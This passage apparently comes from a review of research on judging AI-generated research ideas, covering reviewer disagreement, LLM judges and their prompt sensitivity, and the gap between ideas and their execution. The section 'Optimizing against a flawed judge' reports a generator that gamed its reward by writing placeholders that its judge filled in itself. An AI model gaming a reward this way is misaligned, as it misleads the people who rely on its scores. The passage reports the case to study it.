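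Reviewers agree only modestly even when they have results to read. In 2014 the NeurIPS program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. The committees agreed on only about half of the papers they accepted, according to *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), while committees choosing at random would have agreed on 23.5%.

Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, describe a larger repeat from 2021. Two committees judged each of 882 papers and reached different decisions on 203 of them, or 23.0%. If both committees had accepted papers at random, each taking a share p, they would have disagreed on this share:

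2 × p × (1 − p)

The committees accepted 22.7% of the papers on average. If they had accepted papers at random at that rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1% of all the papers (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). The experts actually disagreed about a third less often. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%.

The committees were better at spotting weak papers than at choosing the best. A paper rejected by one committee had only a 14.9% chance of being accepted by the other. But when they chose papers to highlight at the conference, one committee picked 29 and the other 25, and only three papers were on both lists. Users of ideation systems face the harder task, since they need to find a few excellent ideas among hundreds of decent ones.

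A single expert's scores also vary over time. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers at Duke University rate ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each round contained six machine-generated ideas and one from a published paper. The published idea was the same in both rounds, but nobody told the researchers this.

The repeated idea's average score rose by 0.44 points out of 10, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so the rise could be chance. Despite the study's title, it offers better evidence of noise than of drift. The scores' test–retest reliability was 0.59, where 1 would mean that everyone gave the same score again. The typical error in one score was 1.585 points, so a person's score has to change by at least this much before the change is unlikely to be noise:

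1.96 × √2 × 1.585 = 4.4 points

That is nearly half the scale. However, Zhang and colleagues found no significant change in how much weight the researchers gave to originality, clarity and the other criteria.

Noise of this kind can make a system appear to improve. Between the rounds, the team adjusted its automated evaluator to match the first round's ratings, then used it to choose the ideas for the second. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the old ones, but the unchanged idea's score rose by more. After the team subtracted each person's change on that idea, the new ideas scored 0.16 points lower than the old ones, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45. The adjustment may still have helped a little, but the ratings give no evidence that it did.

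### Whether reviewers reward novelty

Averaging many ratings cancels out random errors but not a preference that the raters share. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues looked for such preferences in a real grant competition at an American medical school in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016). The school received 150 short proposals of hypotheses and approaches to hormone-related diseases. The researchers randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 evaluators, who scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without seeing the applicants' names.

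To measure novelty, Boudreau and colleagues had a librarian label each proposal with the subject headings that PubMed uses, then calculated the share of heading pairs that no earlier article had combined. Proposals with a little novelty scored better than those with none, but the most novel ones scored worse. Evaluators also gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, with a difference of about 1.1 points between the closest and the most distant evaluators. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that experts notice more faults in work they know well, and that highly novel work gets low scores because evaluators judge it by ideas that don't fit it.

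The result about expertise is hard to dispute because assignment was random and the same proposal went to both near and distant evaluators. Novelty, however, can't be assigned at random. The researchers acknowledge that very novel proposals may have worse prospects on average, in which case the low marks were fair.

The Stanford and medical school studies measured novelty differently, which may explain why novelty went with higher overall scores only at Stanford. The Stanford reviewers scored novelty themselves, so liking an idea could have raised both scores, while the medical school's measure came from a database. Medical evaluators also have reason to be more wary of unfamiliar ideas, because a failed medical project can waste years, compared with a few weeks for a failed prompting idea.

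### What scientists would pursue

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, asked whether scientists would pursue a machine's hypothesis in a future paper of their own. They gathered 121,640 recent preprints (papers posted online before journal review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. For each paper, a model extracted the authors' hypotheses and separately described the background and the puzzle. A filter removed descriptions that came too close to revealing the authors' answer. Then 26 language models each proposed as many hypotheses as the authors had.

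The team sent each author five of the hypotheses about their own puzzle. Of the 112,101 people invited, 6,749 took part and produced 25,139 usable sets of ratings. In each set, a scientist scored one hypothesis from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and their own willingness to pursue it.

The raters had just written papers on the puzzles that the hypotheses addressed, and few people knew those puzzles better. But they had a stake in their own answers, and they knew that the hypotheses came from machines. They also didn't rate any hypotheses from other people, so the ratings can show which machine hypotheses scientists prefer, but not whether they would like human ones better.

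The models included GPT-4o, o3, DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and none came from Anthropic. Most date from 2024 or the first half of 2025. Each answered once, without the rounds of criticism and ranking that systems such as Co-Scientist use.

Scientists' willingness to pursue a hypothesis was most strongly associated with how probable they thought it was. When Bao and colleagues compared ratings by the same person, each extra point of probability was associated with 0.31 more points of willingness, versus 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. A hypothesis rated one point more novel and one point less probable would therefore score about 0.19 points lower on willingness. Scientists were also more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, by 0.13 points for each 0.1 increase in cosine similarity after controlling for the other ratings.

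Laudan's distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it allows for work on improbable ideas, but these scientists showed little interest in such work. That may be sensible for each of them, since a researcher needs results to publish, even if their field would learn more from some riskier projects.

Senior scientists rated the hypotheses much as junior ones did but were slightly less willing to pursue them. The most cited scientists in a field were 0.16 points less willing than the least cited, and the gap reached half a point only in social science. Senior researchers may distrust machines, or they may have full schedules and little need for anyone's suggestions. The survey can't separate these explanations because every suggestion came from a machine. Scientists whose earlier papers had involved AI were no more willing than the rest.

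Social scientists gave the lowest ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability. Bao and colleagues think this is because several rival theories can often explain the same social behavior, so a model has no settled view to draw on. They found no sign that models were trained on too little social science. In a sample of training text, phrases from the social-science puzzles were more common than phrases from biology or chemistry. Social scientists may also rate more strictly, which the survey could not rule out.

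### Predicting that nothing will happen

The "no" in the study's title refers partly to null hypotheses. Every statistical test has a null hypothesis as its default, usually that there is no effect, but Bao and colleagues counted only substantive ones, where the researcher predicts that an expected effect is absent. One puzzle was how the political mix of people's social media feeds affects their feelings about the opposing party. The human authors predicted that changing the feeds for six months would make no difference, reasoning that such feelings depend on stable identities. GPT-4o predicted that more content from the other side would reduce hostility, and o3 predicted that the effect would depend on how partisan people already were.

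Human authors proposed at least one substantive null hypothesis in 0.8% of papers. Nearly all the models did so in fewer than 0.4%. In 90.6% of the cases where the human authors had proposed one, no model did. The gap remained when the models received more of the paper's introduction, and appeared again in 10,000 journal articles that had no preprint.

The gap is consistent but amounts to only a few papers in a thousand. Part of it may come from the study's design. The prompt asked for "publishable" hypotheses, and journals are less inclined to publish null results. The human authors had also finished their studies before writing, so some may have found no effect and then presented this as their prediction, which the models could not do.

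Bao and colleagues also looked for a wider trend in 39 million papers in medicine and social science. The share of abstracts without any null statements (reports that an effect was absent) had been falling, but it rose after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In medicine, papers also briefly became more varied and then more alike. The timing suggests that AI may play a part, but the team did not know which scientists had used it. AI editing alone is an unlikely cause, because the number of null statements stayed the same when a model polished 100,000 older abstracts.

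Non-reasoning models, which answer directly, tended to propose similar hypotheses for the same paper. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, produced hypotheses about as varied as the human authors' by the study's embedding measures. The Stanford agent used a model of the older, non-reasoning kind and had to write thousands of ideas on one topic, which is a harder test of variety than proposing a few hypotheses per puzzle.

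### Learning the experts' preferences

Expert ratings are slow and expensive, so many researchers would like a model to supply them. The models Bao and colleagues tested were poor substitutes. No model's scores correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings, so they accounted for at most about 12% of the variation. The models scored nearly everything somewhat above the middle of the scale. They also rated machine hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own; Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36, respectively. Simpler measures of novelty, such as embedding distance and new word sequences, also agreed only weakly with the scientists' ratings.

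The team then trained a reward model, which learns from people's ratings to predict which of two outputs they would prefer. It gives each hypothesis a score and, as with Elo ratings, uses the gap between two scores to estimate how likely a scientist is to prefer one hypothesis to the other. Training adjusts the model so that the hypotheses scientists preferred get higher scores. The table shows how often different methods picked the hypothesis that the scientist had rated higher:

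| Method | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| New reward model, biology | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| New reward model, social science | 64% | 62% | 67% |
| Best existing reward model | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, scoring each hypothesis alone | 43% | 41% | 55% |
| The same model, comparing the two directly | 61% | 59% | 61% |

Some of the figures below 50% may reflect ties, since a judge that gives both hypotheses the same score has not picked either. The new model has a much smaller advantage over judges that compare the two hypotheses directly, although those judges' answers could change when the researchers reworded the question.

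Bao and colleagues point out that their reward model also beat the 61% agreement between independent reviewers at 46 conferences. The comparison is rough, because the reviewers were comparing finished papers while the model was predicting one person's preferences among five short hypotheses. An ideation system trained on such a model would also learn the scientists' preferences, including any tendency to mark down ideas that are too novel.

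### What ratings can establish

Ratings are much better at comparing groups of ideas than at picking out the best one. In the grant competition, Boudreau and colleagues found that the identity of the proposal explained 26% of the variation in scores. If 26% is the reliability r of one score, which is slightly generous, then the average of k scores has this reliability:

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

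With three raters the result is 0.51, so about half of the variation in the averages comes from the raters and chance. With 14 raters, as in the competition, it is 0.83. The Stanford study had two to four reviewers per idea. That was enough to detect a difference of 0.8 points between two sets of 49 ideas, because errors about individual ideas partly cancel out, but not enough to identify the best idea in either set with any confidence.

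Adding more raters would not correct errors that all the raters share. Fourteen reviewers who had never seen the 2023 paper on uncertainty would all call the "resonance" method new, and their agreement would make that mistaken judgment look more reliable.

The Stanford result therefore suggests only that experts who read proposals about prompting found the machine's ideas more novel than ideas their colleagues had written on request. It doesn't show whether the ideas were new to the literature or would work. The systems in all these studies also run mostly on models from 2024 and 2025, so the comparison may be different with newer models. The evidence about reviewers should stay relevant longer, because the people who rate newer models' ideas will probably be just as inconsistent.

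## Language models as judges of ideas

An ideation system can write thousands of proposals in a day, far more than experts have time to read. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026), a computer science professor took about five hours to compare 30 pairs of ideas for novelty. At that pace, looking once at each of the Stanford agent's 4,000 candidates on a single topic would take about 333 hours. Most systems therefore rely on a model judge, a language model instructed to score or compare ideas. The system uses the judge to select ideas, and researchers often use a judge again to report how good the selected ideas are. If both judges make the same mistakes, the reported results will not reveal them.

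### How a model judge works

A pointwise judge reads one idea and gives it a score or a verdict, such as 7 out of 10 or "not novel". A pairwise judge reads two ideas and picks the better one. Judging 100 ideas pointwise takes 100 judgments, while comparing every possible pair takes 4,950. But pointwise judging works only if the judge applies the same standard to every idea. Pairwise judging doesn't have this requirement, and an Elo tournament like Co-Scientist's can turn the choices into a ranking without comparing every pair.

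Models comparing two ideas sometimes favor whichever comes first. The usual remedy is to have the model compare them twice, once in each order. If it picks the nap hypothesis when that comes first and the rotating-shift hypothesis when that comes first, the result is a tie.

A judge can also answer the same question differently on different occasions, so researchers often call it several times and take the majority. If each call is right 70% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of three calls is right 78% of the time:

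0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

The errors are rarely independent, though. A model that has never seen the paper an idea came from will miss the connection on all three calls. Retrieval is meant to fix this.

### A formula that rewording can fool

*LigBench* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these techniques. A model first rewrites each idea under four headings (target, breakthrough, methods and experimental design), so that a more detailed description has less of an advantage. A judge then compares the idea with similar papers from a collection of 11,164 conference submissions with human review scores. After each comparison, an Elo-style formula adjusts the idea's scores for overall quality, contribution and soundness.

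LigBench calculates novelty separately, on a scale from 0 to 5. It searches for related papers, measures their cosine similarity to the idea, and mixes the result with a model's own novelty score:

similarity = 0.6 × highest similarity + 0.4 × average similarity

similarity score = 5 × (1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−12 × (similarity − 0.72))))

novelty = 0.7 × similarity score + 0.3 × model's score

The middle line converts high similarity into low novelty. A similarity of exactly 0.72 gives a score of 2.5, the middle of the scale.

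Suppose a proposal like "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", which gave a published method a new name, is worded so differently that the closest paper has a similarity of only 0.62, and the average is 0.52. The combined similarity is 0.58, which gives a similarity score of 4.2. If the new terms also lead the model to give the idea a 4, its novelty is 0.7 × 4.2 + 0.3 × 4 = 4.1 out of 5.

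In the original wording, the proposal might have a similarity of 0.95 to the closest paper and 0.60 on average. Its similarity score would be 1.3, and if the model again gave it a 4, its novelty would be 2.1. Rewording the proposal therefore nearly doubles its novelty score, though the idea is old. Even if the model recognized the method and gave the reworded proposal a 0, its novelty would still be 2.9, above the middle of the scale.

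In Wang, Zhu and colleagues' tests, combining the model's score with similarity gave a correlation of 0.72 with human novelty judgments, compared with 0.65 for the model alone and 0.70 for similarity alone. The combination therefore improves on both parts for typical ideas. It is weakest on old methods under new names.

LigBench's quality ratings were higher on average for papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 (2.55) than for rejected papers (2.04), as they should be, but ideas that GPT-5.2 wrote from a simple prompt averaged 3.97. It seems more likely that the judge favors the way models write proposals than that these ideas were far better than papers that had passed peer review at a leading conference. The novelty scores, which depend mostly on similarity, support this explanation because they were almost equal (2.58 for GPT-5.2 and 2.63 for the accepted papers).

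### The same ideas under different prompts

Sternlicht and colleagues tested how much a judge's verdicts depend on how researchers set it up. To get ideas with trustworthy novelty labels, they used the public reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026. A model extracted every passage in which a reviewer affirmed or disputed a paper's originality. A PhD student checked 50 of these passages and agreed with the model on 47.

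A paper counted as novel if most of its reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and the conference accepted the paper with a rating in the top tenth of its research area. A paper counted as low-novelty if most reviewers disputed its originality, none praised it, and the conference rejected the paper with a rating in the bottom tenth. This left 154 novel papers and 145 low-novelty ones. Each paper's abstract, with the results removed by a model, served as the idea.

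The researchers made a second comparison group by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 154 ideas, giving it only the name of a research area and no papers or feedback. In the pairwise tests, judges saw a novel paper next to either a low-novelty paper or a generated idea from the same area and had to pick the more novel one.

The six judges were three Claude and three GPT models, all trained before the ICLR submission deadline. In the reference set-up, the prompt told the judge to act as a senior conference reviewer, defined novelty, and warned against giving credit for haphazard combinations of known methods. The judge used extended reasoning where the model supported it and did not search for papers. It compared each pair of ideas three times in each order, and the idea with more of the six votes won. Pointwise judges answered three times, and the majority answer counted.

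The researchers then changed one thing at a time. The table shows pairwise accuracy when the alternative was a generated idea. A tie counts as half a correct answer, so guessing would score 50%.

| Set-up | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 88.0 | 80.5 | 77.3 | 72.1 | 66.6 | 57.1 |
| No warnings about trivial novelty | 83.1 | 70.1 | 68.5 | 58.8 | 57.1 | 44.5 |
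| No definition of novelty at all | 86.0 | 81.2 | 77.3 | 69.5 | 61.7 | 52.3 |
| "Which did reviewers judge novel?" | 100.0 | 94.8 | 84.4 | 95.5 | 82.5 | 66.2 |
| "Which is novel?" | 86.0 | 45.8 | 78.2 | 77.0 | 60.1 | 44.5 |
| "Which did reviewers judge more novel?" | 86.7 | 62.7 | 62.0 | 71.8 | 54.9 | 44.2 |
| Reference plus related papers | 88.3 | 76.3 | 77.6 | 82.8 | 64.6 | 67.9 |

(The quoted questions are paraphrases.) Every judge performed worse without the warnings, which suggests that many of the generated ideas were strings of familiar methods that judges rate too highly unless the prompt warns against it.

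Mentioning reviewers made the largest difference. GPT-5.4 was right 94.8% of the time when the prompt stated that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not. Without that statement, it was right 45.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. If ties count as failures, its accuracy fell from 93.5% to 40.9%, a difference of 52.6 points. Removing the statement lowered Opus 4.6's accuracy by 14 points and GPT-5.2's by 6.

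The prompt that mentions reviewers may do well partly because the labels came from reviewers. A judge could also have scored well by identifying which abstract resembled a real submission, since no reviewer had seen the generated ideas. To test whether writing style explained the swings, Sternlicht and colleagues had a model rewrite every idea as a short plan with a purpose and a mechanism. The swings remained, and GPT-5.4's accuracy when the prompt didn't mention reviewers fell to 22.1%, counting ties as failures.

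The judges were steadier when both ideas came from human papers. They scored between 80% and 87% in the reference set-up, and GPT-5.4 lost only about 7 points when the mention of reviewers was removed. A team that tested its judge only on published papers would therefore have thought GPT-5.4 reliable. These scores are still lower than they should be, because the pairs came from opposite ends of the conference's ratings and should have been easy to tell apart. Real candidates in an ideation system are usually much closer in quality.

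Pointwise judges were unstable on both kinds of idea. On human papers, removing the warnings raised GPT-5.4's score by 10 points but lowered Opus 4.6's by almost 7.

These swings affect comparisons between ideation systems, a common use of judges. The researchers had judges compare ideas from a stronger and a weaker model of the same family. On average, changing the prompt reversed or otherwise altered a quarter to a third of the verdicts. With Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, Opus 4.5 won 38.3% of pairs against Sonnet 4.5 under the reference prompt and 66.9% under the prompt that mentioned reviewers.

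### Why more papers and more thinking helped little

Giving judges five retrieved abstracts on related work improved the two weakest Claude judges by about 11 points each. It made little difference to the others, and GPT-5.4 did slightly worse. Reducing reasoning effort lowered performance by at most 7 points and sometimes improved it.

To find out why retrieval didn't help more, the researchers read ten cases in which it had turned a correct pointwise verdict into a wrong one. In some, the judge had matched each part of a new idea to a different paper and labeled the whole an obvious combination, although reviewers had praised that combination. Someone might dismiss Swanson's hypothesis the same way after reading one paper on fish oil and another on Raynaud's syndrome. In other cases, the judge had correctly labeled an idea as familiar without retrieval, then changed its verdict because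 none of the five retrieved papers contained the whole idea.

Better search did not solve the problem. A judge built on the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, with unlimited web searches, scored 11 points lower than Opus 4.6 did with the five abstracts, and cost ten times as much. Two judges with more elaborate designs, built specifically to assess novelty, scored 8 to 29 points below the cheapest plain prompt. Good retrieval should help, since a judge can't recognize an old idea without knowing the earlier work. But the judge must also work out what the papers imply, and these judges often got that wrong.

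### Were the generated ideas really less novel?

To calculate accuracy on generated ideas, Sternlicht and colleagues assumed that every idea from Sonnet 4.5 was less novel than the human paper beside it, without labeling each one. This seems reasonable, because the human papers were among the most original at a top conference, while the generated ideas were first drafts from a model that was no longer among the strongest. It doesn't conflict with the Stanford study, in which experts found machine ideas more novel, because researchers in that study had thought of most of the human ideas on the spot.

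The professor spent five hours on 30 pairs of ideas, testing the assumption where it was most likely to fail. In 25 of them, Opus 4.6 had preferred the generated idea or failed to choose the human one. Without knowing which idea came from a model, the professor chose the human idea in all 30 pairs and judged none of the generated ideas novel.

That is good evidence that the judge, not the label, was usually wrong in those cases. But it comes from one person, who may have recognized the vaguer style of the generated abstracts, and no expert checked most of the 154 pairs. The finding of instability doesn't depend on the labels, because at most one of two conflicting verdicts can be right. GPT-5.4 gave different verdicts on 55.8% of the pairs with and without the mention of reviewers.

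### When experts and judges disagree

A full research idea is hard to judge because a reader has to assess the method as well as the question. Sinhahajari and colleagues simplified the task in RQ-Bench by using only research questions. They had models reconstruct the 1,434 questions that 746 recent computer science papers addressed, using the gaps in earlier work that the papers' authors had pointed out. Human checkers reviewed 50 of the questions and confirmed that the papers addressed them.

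Each of six language models then read the earlier papers and wrote five questions for each case. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored all the questions from 0 to 3 on originality, non-obviousness, and whether they addressed a gap. The judges scored each question alone in one test, and in another they saw the authors' question together with a model's five questions.

The judges preferred the models' questions, particularly when they saw them side by side with the authors' question. When the judges scored each question alone and both had to agree, the best of GPT-5.5's five questions beat the authors' question for non-obviousness in 27.2% of cases. This share rose to 49.1% when the judges saw the questions side by side. However, comparing the best of five questions with a single question favors the models. A judge that ranked the six questions at random would put a generated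 one first 83% of the time.

Two experts then compared the authors' question with GPT-5.5's best one in 50 cases, without knowing which was which:

| Evaluator | Authors' question less obvious | GPT-5.5's question less obvious | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 39 | 7 | 4 |
| Expert 2 | 28 | 19 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | 41 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 | 26 | 15 |

Both experts preferred the authors' questions overall, while both judges preferred GPT-5.5's. Part of this gap comes from selection, since GPT-5.5's question was chosen for the comparison because it had scored best of five. But selection doesn't explain why the experts liked it less than the authors' question.

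The experts agreed in 60% of cases. Given how often each of them chose each answer, they would have agreed about half the time by chance, so their kappa is only about 0.2. Gemini's kappa with either expert is close to zero, so knowing which question Gemini preferred is almost no help in predicting which one an expert would prefer.

The experts said many of the generated questions were too narrow. In the nurse example, a narrow question would be whether one study's finding still holds with a 20-word memory test instead of a 15-word one. That question addresses a gap, but answering it wouldn't advance the research. Sinhahajari and colleagues asked the judges to score how closely each question was tied to a single source paper, from 0 (broadest) to 3 (narrowest). The authors' questions averaged 0.47, and the broadest of GPT-5.5's averaged 1.17. Comparing embeddings didn't reveal the problem,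 because the authors' questions were slightly more similar to the background papers than the models' questions were.

So the judges could detect narrowness when asked about it, but they didn't count it against a question's novelty and may even have rewarded it. When the researchers rewrote the instructions so that Gemini produced broader questions, the narrowness score of Gemini's questions fell from 1.00 to 0.47, level with the authors' questions. The originality score that the Gemini judge gave Gemini's questions also fell, from 2.39 to 1.90. Both experts still preferred the authors' questions, in 62% and 56% of cases.

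### Scores that stay in the middle

*Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) introduces a larger test, RINoBench, built from papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023. It contains 1,381 ideas, each with a list of related work and a novelty score from 1 (everything already exists) to 5 (highly innovative). The scores come from the papers' reviewers, and the test excludes papers whose reviewers differed by more than one point.

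*Think-Probe-Respond* (Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa, 2026) had six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, score the 277 ideas in its test set. The main measure was macro-F1, which calculates F1 separately for each of the five possible scores and averages the results. The models reached only 15.1 to 17.1 out of 100, lower than the 18.5 or so expected from picking scores at random.

The models did so badly because they gave nearly everything a 3 or a 4. This kept their scores within 0.8 to 1 point of the reviewers' on average, but a judge that gave every idea a 3 would be off by about 0.86. Such scores are of little use for finding the few ideas that deserve a 5. The models' written reasons were better than their scores, and included 61% to 80% of the points that reviewers had made about what was new or already known.

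Schopf and colleagues tried to use this difference. They first have a model discuss an idea's novelty without scoring it. They then feed the model's internal numbers from the end of this discussion to a small statistical classifier trained on ideas with known scores. The classifier predicts the score, and the model writes its final explanation to fit that score.

The method beat the best alternative for each model by an average of 22.3% in relative terms, but macro-F1 still only rose to between 20.0 and 25.2. The method's verdicts were also spread more evenly over the scale. The researchers think the models' internal numbers already contain information about how novel an idea is, but their answers don't reflect it. The classifier may instead have learned from its 1,104 training examples which kinds of discussion go with which scores. The method also needs access to a model's internal numbers,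 which companies don't provide for most of the strongest models.

### Approving studies that cannot work

Judging soundness is a more concrete task, since a model can look for a missing comparison group or a measure that doesn't fit the hypothesis. In *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 12 models judged 1,099 machine-learning proposals before seeing any results. The researchers extracted the proposals from ICLR submissions and labeled them using the reviewers' soundness scores.

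With an ordinary prompt, the models approved 91.8% of the sound proposals on average, but also 74.0% of the unsound ones. Ho and colleagues then told the models to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong. The models now approved only 19.9% of the unsound proposals, but also only 36.2% of the sound ones, and GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal.

Suppose an ideation system writes 1,000 proposals, of which 200 are sound. With the ordinary prompt, the average judge would approve 184 sound proposals and 592 unsound ones, so 24% of the approved proposals would be sound. With the strict prompt, it would approve 72 sound proposals and 159 unsound ones, so 31% would be sound. Choosing at random would give 20%. The strict prompt would improve selection slightly, but the judge would reject 128 of the 200 sound proposals.

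ICLR's reviewers had seen the results, so their scores may reflect problems that nobody could have found in the proposal. To check this, 12 machine-learning researchers judged 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals these researchers judged unsound. The models did detect gross errors. GPT-5.4's approval rate dropped from 77% to 1% when 100 sound hypotheses were paired with experiments that couldn't test them.

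### Optimizing against a flawed judge

A judge's errors matter more when a system uses the judge to search for the best idea. Suppose that the quality of ideas and the judge's errors are independent, and that both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 point. Among 1,000 ideas, the top-scoring one is expected to score about 4.6 points above the mean. On average, half of that lead will reflect quality and the other half will be error in the idea's favor.

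With random errors like these, the winning idea is still better than most. Training a generator to raise its judge's scores is riskier, because the generator can learn to exploit any error that follows a pattern. If a judge gives an extra point for invented terminology, selecting the best of 1,000 ideas will favor proposals that happen to contain some, while training will teach the generator to add it to every proposal. Likewise, training on the Gemini judge's originality scores in RQ-Bench would probably push a generator back toward narrow questions.

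*Debate as Reward* (2026) trained an idea generator with rewards from a judge. The judge was given a research question and the abstract of the real paper that answered it, and it rewarded generated ideas that used a matching method. The generator learned to write placeholders where the idea should have been. The judge then filled in the missing idea in its own reasoning, found that it matched the abstract well, and gave full reward.

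The researchers responded by rewriting the judge's instructions and having several agents debate each verdict. This closes the loopholes people have noticed, but it is harder to know whether any remain, because the score can rise either when the ideas improve or when the generator finds another loophole.

### The case for using them anyway

Model judges are cheap. In Sternlicht and colleagues' study, Opus 4.6 with low reasoning effort judged 308 ideas three times each for $2.59, less than a cent per idea, with a macro-F1 of 85. Model judges can also apply the same instructions to thousands of ideas without fatigue. Even a judge that isn't very good can save experts a lot of time by removing obvious duplicates and plans with gross errors.

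Training on human ratings improves judges considerably. Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to predict which of two papers had received better reviews, and its accuracy on overall quality rose from 51% to 71%. Bao and colleagues' reward model, trained on scientists' own preferences, also beat existing judges. *IdeaReward* (2026) warns that most such models learn from finished papers and a single dominant measure of quality, whereas judging an idea requires assessing its novelty, feasibility and significance separately.

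Experts also often disagree with each other about ideas, so it would be unfair to reject a model judge for failing a test that a typical reviewer would also fail. The RQ-Bench experts had a kappa of about 0.2, and the Stanford reviewers agreed little more often than chance. In LigBench's test on 100 pairs of ideas, the judge matched experts' choices 71% of the time for overall quality and 79% for contribution, which is more often than many experts agree with each other.

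Averaging many people's ratings cancels much of their disagreement, but averaging repeated ratings from one model cancels only its random errors. Using models from different companies may help, although both model judges in RQ-Bench tended to differ from both experts in the same direction. A more direct check is to reword the prompt and see whether the ranking changes. At less than a cent per idea, a team can afford to do this several times before asking an expert to read the top-ranked ideas.

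## What happens when the ideas are carried out

An idea is useful if carrying it out yields something worth having, such as a method that works or an answer that people needed. Ratings can only predict whether it will. Running the proposed study or experiment is the most direct test, but a disappointing result still needs interpreting.

Suppose a hospital runs the nap study, and the nurses who napped remember their training no better than the others. The idea may have been bad. If the proposal tested the nappers at the end of a night shift and the others after a day off, the study could not have isolated the effect of a nap. Or the idea may have been good but the hospital carried it out badly, for example by putting the beds beside a noisy entrance where nobody could sleep. Or the hypothesis may be false, in which case the hospital has still learned not to spend money on naps for this purpose.

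The nap proposal would get a low score for effectiveness in all of these cases, so a good execution study also checks whether people followed the proposal and did competent work. It should check successes the same way, because careless work can make a useless method look effective.

### Forty-three ideas, before and after

In an earlier study by a Stanford team, reviewers rated a model's research ideas as more novel than researchers' ideas. The team then tested the ideas in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), recruiting 43 researchers to carry out proposals from that study, 19 written by people and 24 by an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To keep researchers from choosing the ideas they liked best, the team randomly assigned each of them a proposal on one of their preferred topics, without revealing whether a person or the agent had written it.

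The researchers had three months and earned $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus. Each worked 103 hours on average and handed in code and a short paper. They could change experimental details, such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Both groups made about three changes per project. The team stopped one other project because its idea was so vague that the researcher had to invent the method.

Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects. The table compares these scores with the ones that the same ideas had received as proposals, on a scale from 1 to 10:

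| Quality | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Machine ideas, before | Machine ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Between the proposal and the finished project, scores for the machine ideas fell by one to two points on every measure, while the human ideas fell only in the overall score. Si and colleagues call this change the ideation–execution gap. The machine ideas' novelty scores fell by a point even though running an experiment doesn't change how new an idea is, probably because working code makes a known method easier to recognize.

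Bad execution probably doesn't explain the difference. Reviewers scored how faithfully each project followed its proposal, and the averages were 6.48 for human ideas and 6.42 for machine ideas. The code received the same average score in both groups. Researchers spent less time on the machine ideas, 94 hours compared with 113 for the human ideas, but they reported knowing those topics slightly better.

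### Why the fall is significant and the final difference is not

After execution, the human ideas scored higher on all four qualities. If each of the 181 reviews counts as independent evidence, the lead is statistically significant for every quality except novelty. But reviews of the same project are not independent. If each idea counts once, using the average of its reviews, the comparison is between 19 human ideas and 24 machine ideas, and none of the final differences is significant.

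The difference between the two falls remains significant even when each idea counts once. For effectiveness, it consists of the lead that the machine ideas lost plus the deficit they ended with:

difference in falls = (6.00 − 4.83) + (4.78 − 4.13) ≈ 1.83

This is almost three times the final difference of 0.66, and its margin of error is also larger, but by less than a factor of three. The p-values, which measure how easily chance alone could produce differences this large, were 0.003 for the falls and 0.27 for the final scores.

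Si and colleagues give another reason, which is that comparing each idea with itself removes the differences in quality between ideas. That is true of many before-and-after studies, but it depends on the scores before and after being related:

variance of the change = variance before + variance after − 2 × covariance

The last term makes the change easier to measure only if ideas that score well as proposals also tend to score well as projects. In this study that correlation was mostly weak, and the machine proposals that reviewers found most exciting tended to become the less exciting projects. So the result is significant mainly because the change was so large.

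Chance may explain part of the difference between how far the scores fell for machine ideas and for human ideas. In the full rating study, machine ideas averaged about 5.5 for expected effectiveness and human ideas 5.13, but the ideas used in the execution study averaged 6.00 and 4.83. Some of that wider gap was probably rater error, which new reviewers would not repeat. When the falls are measured from the full study's averages, the difference between them shrinks from 1.8 to about 1.0 for effectiveness and from 1.8 to about 1.4 for excitement. This correction is rough, but it suggests that the difference is real and smaller than the published figures.

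The study therefore gives good evidence that the machine ideas lost their lead over the human ones, but only weak evidence that they were worse.

### What the reviewers had missed

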